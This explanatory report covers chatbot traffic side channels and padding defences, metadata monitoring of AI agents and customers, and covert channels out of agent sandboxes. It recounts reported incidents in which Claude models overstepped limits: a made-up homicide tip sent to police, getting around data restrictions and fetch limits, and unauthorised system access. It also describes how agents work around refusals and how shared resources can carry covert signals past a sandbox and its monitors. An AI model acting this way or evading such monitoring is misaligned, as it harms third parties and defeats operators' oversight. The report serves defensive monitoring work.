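| Add 0 to 15 random bytes to each | For example 11, 7, 18, 12 | 49 bytes on average | None |
| Send all four together | 19 | 19 bytes | 60 milliseconds |
| Send all four together, padded to 32 bytes | 32 | 32 bytes | 60 milliseconds |

Padding each piece to 16 bytes hides its length, but an observer can still count the four pieces and see when each one arrives. The padding also hides lengths only if every piece fits within 16 bytes. The service would have to send a 20-byte piece as 32 bytes, which would reveal that it was unusually long.

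Sending the four tokens together hides their individual lengths and the gaps between them. But the first word can't appear until the model has written the fourth token, and the observer still sees the total length of 19 unless the service also pads the group. Users probably wouldn't notice the 60-millisecond delay. With groups of 25 tokens, text would arrive in half-second jumps, which some people would find irritating.

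Padding more than triples the text here, from 19 bytes to 64, but adds proportionally much less to the total traffic because each piece travels in a much larger wrapper. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, published in March 2024, gives an example in which a four-letter token produced a packet of length 95, so the wrapper took up about 91 bytes. With wrappers of that size, the four pieces come to 383 bytes without padding and 428 with it, an increase of 12%. Sending them as one padded group takes only 123 bytes, because the group needs one wrapper instead of four.

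Random padding hides the length of a single piece fairly well, but it averages out over many pieces. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 31 random bytes to each of 300 pieces. The observer can't tell how much it added to any one of them, but can expect a total of about 4,650 bytes, give or take 160. If the answer is 1,200 bytes long, the observer can estimate its length to within about 13%. Sun and Xiao note that random padding also averaged out over repeated requests when websites used it against BREACH, an older attack on encrypted web pages. Fixed padding doesn't have this weakness, which is a good reason to prefer it where the software allows.

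### What the defences achieved in tests

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences against their *Whisper Leak* classifiers. They scored the classifiers by area under the precision-recall curve, as in their main results, rather than by accuracy.

| Defence | Model and host | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini, Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Groups of five tokens | GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
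| Dummy packets | GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The researchers tested padding on a live service, collecting new traffic with the defence on and off. They simulated the other two defences by altering existing recordings. They chose GPT-4o mini for this comparison because it was highly exposed and hard to protect, so the table shows something close to the worst case.

Dummy packets worked much better on some other models. For classifiers that used only sizes, they lowered the score from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 Mini and from 87.8% to 70.8% for DeepSeek R1 on Microsoft's service. They made no useful difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash (81.0% before and 81.7% after). Timing scores mostly fell by three to eight points. The dummy packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

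In the simulations, sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. Grouping protected real services less well, so a provider shouldn't assume that five tokens is enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent nearly 18 tokens at a time, yet the projected precision at 5% recall was still 100%. The simulations used groups of equal size, but a real service may send whatever has accumulated, and the varying group sizes could reveal information.

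Microsoft concluded that random padding makes the attack no longer a practical risk on its own service. That may be right, but the published score of 92.9% with padding isn't enough to establish it. In the main test, the same model on the same host scored 93.4% without padding, and the attack was still projected to reach 100% precision at 5% recall. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the tests used different recordings. The useful figure would be the attack's precision against the padded service when the target topic is rare, which the paper doesn't give.

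*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2025) tested defences on a different task, sorting conversations into ten medical or ten legal topics. On DeepSeek's API, a classifier given the text lengths and the number of tokens released at each step was right 94% of the time for medical topics and 89% for legal ones. Without the lengths, its accuracy fell to 73% and 54%, and padding had about the same effect. Padding therefore helped a good deal, but accuracy stayed well above the 10% expected from guessing. Much of the remaining leakage came from the uneven way the model released its tokens, which padding doesn't change.

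They also simulated dummy packets by inserting copies of real ones at random positions. Adding up to 20% more packets lowered the attack's accuracy by only two percentage points on average. With one dummy for every two real packets, accuracy on DeepSeek's API fell to about 23%, but on a chatbot built on GPT-4o it was still 90% for legal topics and 83% for medical ones. Accuracy on the chatbot fell below 40% only with one dummy per real packet. The results were erratic (one series rose from 69% to 94% when the share of dummies went from 1% to 5%), so the exact thresholds are unreliable. Still, adding a small share of dummy packets seems to waste bandwidth.

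### What providers have deployed

Cloudflare deployed the first of these fixes after Weiss and colleagues told it about the token-length leak. To every message it streams, it added a field called "p" that holds a random number of characters. Customers didn't have to change their software. The company also began padding all streamed answers, from any model provider, that pass through its AI Gateway, a relay between applications and providers.

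McDonald and Bar Or notified providers about *Whisper Leak* in June 2025. In August, OpenAI added a similar field called "obfuscation", and xAI also addressed the problem, though McDonald and Bar Or don't describe how xAI did so. Mistral added a padding field in September, and Microsoft copied OpenAI's approach in October for the models it hosts on Azure.

Some other providers declined to fix the leak, and several never replied despite repeated attempts to contact them. The paper doesn't name either group, so a buyer has to ask the provider directly or capture and inspect some traffic. A missing padding field doesn't prove that a provider refused, because it may group tokens instead.

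OpenAI's padding is still on by default. According to OpenAI's *Get a model response*, a developer documentation page that mentions GPT-5.6, customers can switch it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI. It is worth searching a company's code for this setting, because an engineer may have turned the padding off to reduce costs without telling the people responsible for privacy.

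In their October 2025 survey of deployments, Zhang and colleagues found the strongest protection on the chat websites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most of which both grouped and padded their answers. An observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes. They credit only Cloudflare with padding API traffic, but OpenAI's documentation shows that OpenAI now does this too.

The survey also found that a provider's padding doesn't cover the link between a customer's server and its users, which a buyer could easily miss. Suppose a clinic builds a symptom checker on a padded API. The clinic's server removes the padding from each answer and streams the text to patients through its own website. Popular software for building chat websites doesn't pad that second link, so someone on a patient's wifi may see the length of every token. Cloudflare's gateway has the same limit because it protects only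 its connection to the caller, which here is the clinic's server. The clinic has to pad the link to patients itself or turn off streaming there.

### Why hiding one feature is rarely enough

Research on website fingerprinting found weaknesses in efficient traffic defences long before chatbots. Dyer, Coull and colleagues subtitled their 2012 paper *Why Efficient Traffic Analysis Countermeasures Fail*. Low-overhead defences disguise individual packets but leave coarse features, such as total data volume and transfer time, which can be enough to identify a page. Mathews and colleagues returned to the question in 2023 for a newer generation of efficient defences, after attacks had become much stronger.

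In a benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, a classifier identified models with 95.7% accuracy. Its accuracy hardly changed when they retrained it without the packet-size statistics (95.8%) or without the timing statistics (95.7%), because the burst statistics contained much of the same information. This shows that an observer may lose little when a provider hides only one kind of measurement. The test doesn't simulate a defence exactly, because real padding would also change the size of the bursts.

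Pouryousef and colleagues suggest two defences, rewording prompts and varying the temperature, because both disrupted their classifier. Rewording was more effective, lowering the classifier's score from 93.2% to 69.5%. The results for temperature followed no clear pattern (75.0% at 0.3, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80.0% at 1.5). The classifier had learned its fingerprints before these changes. If a company wrapped every prompt in the same way, an observer could collect new examples and learn the new pattern. Both methods can also change the model's answer, which padding never does.

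They argue that an effective defence has to shape the whole traffic profile, including sizes, timing, bursts and how an answer progresses. Their results make this plausible, but they didn't build or test such a defence.

Constant-rate sending comes closest to hiding the size and timing of traffic completely. The service sends packets of one size at fixed intervals and fills them with padding when there is no text. At 20 packets of 256 bytes a second, this uses about 18 megabytes an hour, while someone who receives twenty 300-token answers an hour would otherwise use less than 1 megabyte. The difference is trivial on a home connection, but a provider with a million open sessions would be sending about 41 gigabits a second, nearly all of it padding. Larger files are the main obstacle, since a 5-megabyte image would take 16 minutes at this rate. The stream also has to continue after the answer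 ends, or an observer can tell how long the answer took.

Traffic shaping can also be less rigid. McDonald and Bar Or describe NetShaper, a system on the network path that adjusts packet sizes and timing at regular intervals. It sets a mathematical limit on how much the traffic can reveal, and the operator can loosen that limit to save bandwidth.

For an ordinary chat service, grouping tokens and padding each group to one fixed size is probably the best choice, because it hides more than padding alone and can use less bandwidth than an undefended stream. However, Zhang and colleagues tested their attack only on the six weaker kinds of deployment in their survey, not on the websites that both group and pad tokens, so they did not measure how well the combination works. Sending text at a constant rate makes sense for a service whose users could be imprisoned for asking a question.

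### Defences for agents

Padding changes the packets on a connection but not where the connection goes. If an agent on someone's laptop opens an abortion clinic's website, the internet provider sees the hostname even if the agent pads its traffic. Padding also doesn't change the order in which the agent searches, waits and uploads. For teams of agents in the benchmark, the classifier still identified the type of task more than half the time without any information about size. Grouping and padding didn't stop Zhang and colleagues' AgentPrint system either.

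A relay, such as a VPN server or a company's own proxy, can hide the agent's destinations by forwarding its traffic, so that an observer near the user sees only a connection to the relay. Jeong and colleagues consider VPNs and anonymity systems the only robust safeguard against the leak they measured. But the relay's operator can see the destinations, so the user needs a good reason to trust the operator more than the internet provider.

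Sizes and pauses remain visible on the way to the relay, but they are harder to interpret when many agents share one tunnel. A company with hundreds of agents in an office could get this benefit just by sending them all through the same tunnel, but a person with one agent at home could not.

Batching tool calls could hide some of the workflow. The agent requests ten pages together and sends the results to the model in a single upload, instead of fetching and sending them one at a time. An observer of the link to the model then sees one pause and one large transfer. But the agent has to wait for the slowest page, and it can't use the first page to decide whether it needs the second. It may then visit more sites, which makes things worse for anyone without a relay. Neither Jeong and colleagues nor Pouryousef and colleagues tested batching, so a company that tries it should measure whether it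 helps.

Decoy tasks are the agent's version of dummy packets. Jeong and colleagues found that decoys worked less well when the agent mixed all the real and decoy visits in random order, though they had expected mixing to help. With one decoy, guesses about the purpose of the prompt scored 0.725 with full mixing and 0.61 when each task's visits stayed in sequence. The scores were also higher with mixing for three and five decoys. The difference could be chance, but these results give no reason to mix the visits.

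Decoys written for an invented person with different traits from the user's lowered the median score for guessing occupational traits from 0.90 to 0.68. Scores for demographic traits fell by only 8%, and those for behavioural traits didn't change.

It's often better for an agent not to visit a revealing site. Jeong and colleagues suggest that it could use broad sources such as Wikipedia, or the model's own knowledge, when these are good enough. An internet provider learns much less from a visit to Wikipedia than from a visit to a site about one disease. This works for general background but not for specific details such as a clinic's opening hours.

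### Testing the defence

Almost any defence looks good when tested against a classifier trained on undefended traffic. If a provider adds ten bytes to every packet, the old classifier may fail completely because none of the sizes match what it learned. But the new sizes contain the same information, so a classifier trained on them would do as well as before. An observer who can buy an account can collect defended traffic for that training as easily as the provider can. The same caution applies to the benchmark's result for reworded prompts.

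A fair test starts with new recordings of the same prompts with the defence on and off, collected over the same days so that changes in server load don't distort the comparison. The tester trains one classifier on each set and tests it on held-out prompts from that set. Several types of classifier are worth trying, including some that use only sizes and some that use only times, because a defence can defeat one and barely affect another. If the defence adds random padding or dummy packets, the training data should contain many random versions of each answer. Otherwise the classifier may memorise the noise, and its poor score will make the defence look stronger than it is.

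The results should include precision at the rate the sensitive topic really occurs, since a five-point fall in the area under the curve could make a large practical difference or none. They should also include the number of extra bytes sent and the wait for the first word on both slow and typical connections. If the wait is annoying, someone will eventually switch the defence off.

The recordings have to come from the users' own connection. The clinic therefore has to record the patient's connection to the website, even if the provider has published excellent results for its API. The clinic should repeat the test when it changes provider, model or website software, because any of these can change how the text reaches the patient.

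## Using metadata to monitor agents and customers

The patterns that padding hides from outsiders are useful to the people who run AI systems. A company can use them to monitor its agents, a model provider to monitor its customers, and a cloud host to monitor the machines it rents out, all without reading prompts. Companies and providers also have much better data than an on-path observer, because their logs contain the names of tools that the observer would have to infer from pauses between packets.

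### What an operator can log without reading content

| Record | Usual source | What a change may indicate | A common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and their order | Agent software | Work outside the agent's task | A new feature |
| Call rate | Agent software or model provider | A runaway loop, or automated use of a personal account | End-of-month work |
| Destinations | Network proxy | Data going to a stranger, or an isolated test that isn't isolated | A supplier with a new web address |
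| Data volumes | Network proxy | Bulk copying | A backup |
| Token counts | Model provider | Someone else using the account | Longer documents |
| Errors and retries | Agent software | An agent trying to get past a refusal | An outage |
| Account and payment links | Billing system | Many accounts under one person's control | A university paying for its students |

Every change in the table can have an innocent cause, so combinations and order are more informative than single records. An agent that opens a website before reading customer records is probably doing research, but one that opens an unfamiliar website after reading them may be sending them somewhere. Three timeouts followed by a success usually mean a slow server, while three refusals followed by a success through a different tool suggest that the agent worked around a restriction.

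The records come from different systems, so they need a shared session identifier and accurate clocks. Otherwise the network team may know that a machine sent 500 megabytes at 3 a.m. but not which agent was responsible or who started the task.

### OpenTelemetry's record format

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, so that records from different programs can be combined. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. All the spans from one request form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents.

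The example below shows part of what an operator might record when an agent queries a model for its next step and then runs the tool the model selected. The field names come from lists that OpenTelemetry and the monitoring company Honeycomb publish, and the values are invented.

| Field | Model call | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.conversation.id | session-4821 | session-4821 |
| gen_ai.agent.name | claims-summary | claims-summary |
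| gen_ai.operation.name | chat | execute_tool |
| gen_ai.tool.name | | query_claims |
| gen_ai.usage.input_tokens | 14,200 | |
| gen_ai.usage.cache_read.input_tokens | 12,900 | |
| gen_ai.usage.output_tokens | 310 | |
| Start and end | 09:02:07 to 09:02:11 | 09:02:11 to 09:02:14 |

A few dozen rows like this show how the agent worked, in what order and how fast, but not which claims it looked up.

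The generative AI fields mainly describe models and tools. An operator still needs network logs to find out how much data a tool sent and where, and billing records to find out who paid.

The format is also still changing, and the official status of the conventions for model calls is "Development". OpenObserve, another monitoring company, considers the basic chat fields mature enough for everyday use but notes that those for agents are still evolving. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, 1.39 added conventions for MCP, 1.40 added cached tokens, and 1.41 added reasoning tokens and required the tool's name in the title of each tool span. These changes can break alerts without anyone noticing, because a rule that looks for the old provider field will match nothing after an upgrade, and the lack of alerts will look like good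 behaviour. Operators should therefore store the version of the conventions with each record and regularly test every alert by triggering it on purpose.

OpenTelemetry's conventions make recording prompts and responses optional. Honeycomb recommends recording them to help find the cause of a fault, but warns that this captures personal and sensitive data. It advises operators to remove such data before storage, or to capture content only outside live systems. An operator that wants a metadata-only log should inspect some real records, because the libraries that produce them may have their own defaults. It should also check error messages and full web addresses, which often contain file names or search terms.

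### A worked example

Suppose an insurer runs an agent that summarises the week's claims and emails a report to an outside accountant. The insurer has records of 400 earlier sessions to compare with two new ones.

| Field | Range in earlier sessions | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 10–19 minutes | 14 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Model calls | 18–30 | 22 | 25 |
| Output tokens | 7,000–12,000 | 9,100 | 9,400 |
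| Order of tools | Query, read, write, email | Query, read, write, email | Query, read, upload, write, email |
| Destinations | Claims database, file store, mail server | The same three | The same three and an outside file-sharing site |
| Data sent outside | 0.5–3 MB | 1 MB | 480 MB |
| Refused calls | 0–2 | 1 | 6, all before the upload |

Session A is routine. Session B differs in its destination, the volume it sent out, the upload step and the refused calls, but its duration, model calls and token counts are normal. Token counts can stay normal during a large upload because the tool sends the file and the model only has to write the file's name. An insurer that monitored only its bill from the model provider would therefore have missed Session B.

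Combining fields also keeps the number of alerts manageable. Suppose the insurer's agents run 2,000 sessions a day and 3% of them contact a site the agent has never used. An alert for every new site would give staff 60 cases a day, and they would soon stop reading them. If only one in 200 of those sessions also sends more than ten times the agent's previous maximum, alerting only when both happen would give about two cases a week. Most of those would still be false alarms if theft is rare, for the same base-rate reason as in chat traffic. Session B could be innocent, for instance if the insurer changed its backup supplier the day before, so the metadata justifies a closer look but doesn't establish wrongdoing.

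Some harmful sessions leave no unusual metadata. Suppose another of the insurer's agents receives a repair garage's invoice with new bank details and enters them in the payment system. The garage may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have forged the invoice. In both cases the agent calls the same tool and contacts the same internal server. It also sends the same number of bytes, because the real and fraudulent account numbers have the same number of digits. The logs of the two sessions therefore differ only in the time.

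Reading the content would help, but it might not be enough, because the fraudster deceived the agent and its reasoning would look equally sensible in both cases. Someone has to compare the account number with an independent record or phone the garage. The insurer should require that check for every change of bank details, whatever the logs look like.

### Detecting large-scale copying of a model

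Model providers have used metadata most publicly against unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Distilling one's own models is normal, but in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

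| Company | Exchanges | Signals that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods, request metadata |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

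The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. Some were probably much busier, but a developer with a coding agent can easily make 700 requests in a week. A simple cap on each account would therefore have missed much of this activity. Anthropic found it by linking the accounts to one another, and in some cases other companies in the industry confirmed seeing the same activity on their own platforms.

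Anthropic also examined the content of prompts. One example it gives is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It also built classifiers to detect prompts that try to draw out the model's step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic used metadata to link the accounts and help identify their owners, and worked out the accounts' purpose from the repetitive prompts. A large company whose employees all start work at nine and share a payment card could produce some of the same metadata.

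Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, but it published neither the underlying records nor the number of innocent accounts its systems flagged. One signal was that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, but many ordinary customers also switch to a new model on the day it comes out. Request metadata that matches the profiles of particular employees would be much stronger evidence if outsiders could examine it.

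Other providers have reported similar campaigns. TechInformed describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that Google said targeted Gemini's reasoning. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of the largest known attack of this kind. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes activity that began in the first week of July. OpenAI linked a core group of accounts to Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

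American security agencies now give general advice about such signals. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) recommends looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, traffic on the scale of a large business, and usage out of proportion to the subscription. Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* reports that the advisory also lists logins from many network addresses and round-the-clock use without the breaks a person would take. Security Affairs comments that any one of these signals alone might mean nothing.

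That caution matters more now that so many customers run agents. An agent works through the night, reaches its usage limit on its first day and may run on servers in several countries. Providers need to compare an agent's account with other agent accounts, because it will always look suspicious next to the account of a person typing questions.

The agencies also recommend that providers compare activity across model companies, cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign may be visible only in their combined records. Sharing these records would probably improve detection, but it would also give more companies data on more customers. Resellers also make errors more likely. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers, so an investigator who treated all of the network's requests as copying would wrongly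 implicate those customers.

### Classifying workloads from the cloud

A cloud host that only rents out machines doesn't have token counts or tool names, but *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that it could still help governments enforce AI rules. The paper proposes that the host use non-confidential information, most of which it already has, to determine what type of work a customer is doing, such as large-scale training or inference (running a finished model), and how much computation that work has consumed.

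The amount is fairly easy to estimate:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × average utilisation × seconds

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in total. The host may not know the utilisation exactly, but anything from 20% to 60% gives a total between 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 4.7 × 10²⁵. That whole range is above 10²⁵, the amount of training computation beyond which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The host could therefore tell, without looking inside the machines, that the job was big enough to pass this threshold.

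It is harder to tell whether the job was training. Training a large model typically keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks while they exchange large amounts of data. Inference for the public rises and falls with the time of day, and groups of chips can work more independently. But reinforcement learning, now a large part of how companies train models, combines training and inference, because the model generates huge numbers of answers and is then trained on them. It is even harder to determine the job's purpose, because a model for designing medicines and one for designing poisons could use the same chips for the same number of days.

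Public testing of the idea has been limited, and no major cloud host appears to have published the error rates of such a classifier on its real customers. Pouryousef and colleagues' results suggest that the activity of agent teams can leave a recognisable pattern, but they come from a small local test, not a cloud host's usage data. Efforts to detect distillation relied on model providers' logs, which are far more detailed than those of a host that only rents out machines. A convincing test would need a large sample of ordinary scientific computing, jobs that mix training with inference, and customers who split their work among several hosts for commercial reasons. Until someone runs such a test, estimates of how much computation a customer used deserve more confidence than labels for what the customer was doing.

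### How long Anthropic took to find unintended actions

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reviews actions that Claude took on real websites and groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

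The best-documented case is a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that one page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

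*Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (Novaknown, 2026) dates the tip to 18 July and its discovery in Anthropic's own test logs to 28 September, 72 days later. The police did not know about the tip during that time because the notification email had gone to their spam folder. They called the delay "unacceptable", and *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) also reports their complaint that nobody had told them for months.

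A metadata rule that paused any form submission to a police or government site could have caught the tip that night instead of much later. An alert for unfamiliar destinations would have been useless, because the test sent the model to random sites, nearly all of them unfamiliar. Someone would still have had to read the paused form, since a search box on a government site can produce the same kind of request. Only the content shows that the model made the story up. The model claimed to have seen someone who matched a description, but the page contained no description.

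The other three kinds of action probably differ in how visible they are in metadata. A list of destinations would reveal the link-shortening services. Getting restricted data might look like an ordinary download to anyone who didn't know about the fee. A request that exploits a software flaw can be the same size as a harmless one, so a reviewer would usually need to read its contents.

Anthropic had already carried out a much larger search for more serious incidents, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. In August, the company found a fourth incident in that set, from January, at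 least six months earlier.

It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The first stage searched the text of the transcripts for metadata-like clues and removed 98% of the material before the expensive review began. A network log would have been a more direct source. In all four incidents, a configuration error had connected the test to the open internet, although Claude had been told it had no internet access. Someone watching the network could have recognised the problem from the first outside connection. Metadata is most useful in cases like this, where there are normally no outside connections and even one is worth investigating.

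Anthropic has since moved towards faster detection. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October review, the company switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these".

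### Metadata or content

The first argument for relying on metadata is that collecting it takes few resources. If each record takes up one kilobyte, an operator with ten million tool calls a day would collect about ten gigabytes a day, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Reading the content with another model takes far more resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

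Metadata is also available when content isn't, for example when a customer has encrypted its data or its contract forbids the provider from keeping prompts. Monitoring metadata also means that strangers don't have to read most users' conversations. And metadata doesn't depend on what an agent says about its work. If an agent describes an upload as a routine backup, a proxy that all its traffic must pass through will still record 480 megabytes going to a new address.

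People who favour monitoring content reply that metadata rarely shows what someone was trying to do. The forged invoice and the police tip support this view, as does OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), a report on banned accounts that probably originated in China. The users connected through VPNs, but so do many people with good reasons for privacy. OpenAI's case depended on what the users asked for, which included comments and cartoons attacking American technology policy.

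An agent's written reasoning can add to the evidence from metadata, for example by showing that the agent knew about a restriction before working around it. But the reasoning may be incomplete, so a lack of incriminating evidence in it doesn't prove innocence.

The largest companies seem to have concluded that metadata alone isn't enough to monitor their most capable models. Anthropic, for example, has decided to keep those models' prompts and outputs for 30 days. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by a model that reviews the work, automated investigators and finally people. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors all its internal uses that involve tools.

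Most smaller operators can use both metadata and content. They can log metadata for everything and use it to choose which sessions to review more closely. This misses harm that looks routine in the metadata, so they should also check the content of a few kinds of action every time, such as payments, deletions, and messages to the authorities. Reviewing a random sample of ordinary sessions is useful too, because otherwise they won't find out what the metadata rules miss.

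### What monitoring costs the people it covers

Anthropic traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, which also shows how much metadata can reveal about a person. An employer could use similar metadata to find out which employee asked an agent about trade unions, or who was working at 2 a.m. the night before a leak to a newspaper. Tool names and a person's choice of agents can be just as revealing, and an activity log stores all of this together under the user's name.

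Access limits can reduce the danger. Staff who review alerts rarely need names, so the log can identify each user by a code, with the key kept in a separate system that fewer people can open. Each use of the key should require a stated reason and be recorded for review by someone outside the monitoring team. Operators should also decide in advance what the log may be used for. Managers who can use a security log to measure productivity will eventually do so, and employees will start to avoid the monitored tools.

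Deletion dates are harder to set, because investigators may need old records. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 30 days, the record of the police tip would have been gone six weeks before anyone looked for it. Even 90 days would have been too short for the January incident. But a log that covers several years is much more useful to a thief, and a court can order the operator to hand it over.

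A reasonable compromise is to keep different types of records for different periods. An operator might delete content after 30 days unless an alert has flagged it, keep detailed metadata for six months to a year, and after that keep only daily totals without user codes. Records of tests on invented data can be kept longer because they involve no real users. Someone has to check that expired records are also deleted from backups and from any copy that a monitoring company holds.

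False alarms also harm customers, and how much depends on the operator's response. A customer whose account is suspended at least knows about it and can appeal. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make them less useful as training data. If the suspicion is wrong, an innocent customer pays for worse answers without finding out. A hospital research group that runs thousands of similar prompts overnight could easily match several of the warning signs. Providers that adopt this measure should first have a person review both the metadata and the prompts, and they should publish how often they later reverse the decision.

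## Finding and limiting covert channels around isolated agents

Companies often run agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. A sandbox can block ordinary messages, but it can't easily stop an agent from signalling through a resource it shares with other programs, such as a disk or a job queue. The agent also uses these resources in its normal work, so activity logs may show nothing odd.

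Military computing had the same problem decades ago, when one machine held both secret and unclassified files. Engineers had to stop programs working on the secret files from passing anything to programs used by people without clearance. Millen (1987) points out that covert channels exist even when the rules on file access seem airtight, because a computer gives out information in other ways. For example, an error message refusing access to a file gives the program information.

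Covert channel analysis builds on Lampson's work on confinement. The analyst lists everything that programs share, identifies who can change and who can observe each item, and estimates how fast information could pass through it. The operator then removes each channel, slows it down, audits it or accepts it.

### Listing what is shared

Analysts usually look for covert channels with the method in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983). They draw a table with a row for each operation a program can perform and a column for each property of a shared resource. An R in a cell means the operation reveals the property, and an M means the operation modifies it.

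Suppose two agents work in separate sandboxes but use the same file store and job queue. Part of their matrix might look like this.

| Operation | Free space in the store | Length of the job queue | Service status page | Agent's own scratch folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a file to the store | R, M | | | |
| Submit a job | | M | | |
| Open the status page | | R (indirect) | R | |
| Write to the scratch folder | | | | R, M |

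The first R is easy to miss. Saving a file fails when the store is full, so an agent that gets the error message learns something about the free space. The indirect R comes from a longer chain. The status page shows "busy" when the queue is long, so an agent that can open the page learns about the queue without access to it. The analyst has to keep following such chains until no new entries appear.

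Any column that contains both an R and an M needs a closer look. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, lists four possible conclusions. The two programs may already be allowed to communicate, the property may reveal nothing useful, or the sender and receiver may be the same program, as with the scratch folder. Otherwise, the analyst records a potential channel, as with the free space and the queue.

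Some potential channels are harmless because the conditions for using them never arise. Young lists these conditions in the university lecture *Detecting Covert Channels*. Both programs need access to the same property, which the sender must be able to change and the receiver must be able to observe. There must also be a way to start both programs and put their actions in sequence. A defender only has to break one of these conditions, for instance by resetting the shared store before the next agent starts.

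The matrix can miss covert channels if the inventory used to build it is incomplete. Gligor describes a check on three internal variables of Secure Xenix, a secure version of the Unix operating system. Analysts working from the reference manuals missed about half of the relevant operations that an automated analysis of the source code found for one variable, and a third for another. A company that lists its agents' shared resources from an architecture diagram will probably make similar mistakes, so it should also inspect the running system.

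A stricter approach, called noninterference, doesn't need a list of channels. Let *w* be any sequence of inputs to the system that ends with an input from program B, and let B(*w*) be the response that B gets to that last input. Program A does not interfere with B if, for every such sequence,

B(*w*) = B(*w* with all of A's inputs removed)

If agent B would receive the same responses had agent A never existed, A can't tell B anything. Gligor considers it impractical to prove this fully for large systems with many shared variables. An operator can still test it roughly by running B's task while A is busy and again while A is idle, then comparing everything B receives, including response times. A consistent difference points to a possible channel. Finding no difference in a few hundred runs is weaker evidence that no channel exists, because the test may not have included the operation that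 would reveal one.

### Estimating how fast information could pass

For a channel without errors, the rate depends mainly on how long each signal takes. Gligor gives a simple estimate:

rate = 1 ÷ (time to change + time to observe + 2 × time to switch programs)

For one shared table in Secure Xenix, these times were 3.05, 12.1 and 3 milliseconds, giving a rate of about 47 bits per second. Millen's more exact method, based on information theory, gave 47.6 bits per second.

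Real channels have errors, because other programs also use the disk or the queue. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed how to calculate the capacity of a noisy channel. In the simplest case, each use of the channel carries one of two signals, and the receiver misreads either one with probability *p*. The capacity in bits per use is

C = 1 − H(*p*), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

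With no errors, each use carries one bit. If the receiver is wrong half the time, the capacity is zero, because the receiver could do just as well by tossing a coin. With an error rate of 10%, H is 0.469 and the capacity is 0.531 bits per use. At ten uses a second, that is 5.3 bits per second.

The table shows what happens when a defender makes this channel noisier, slower or both.

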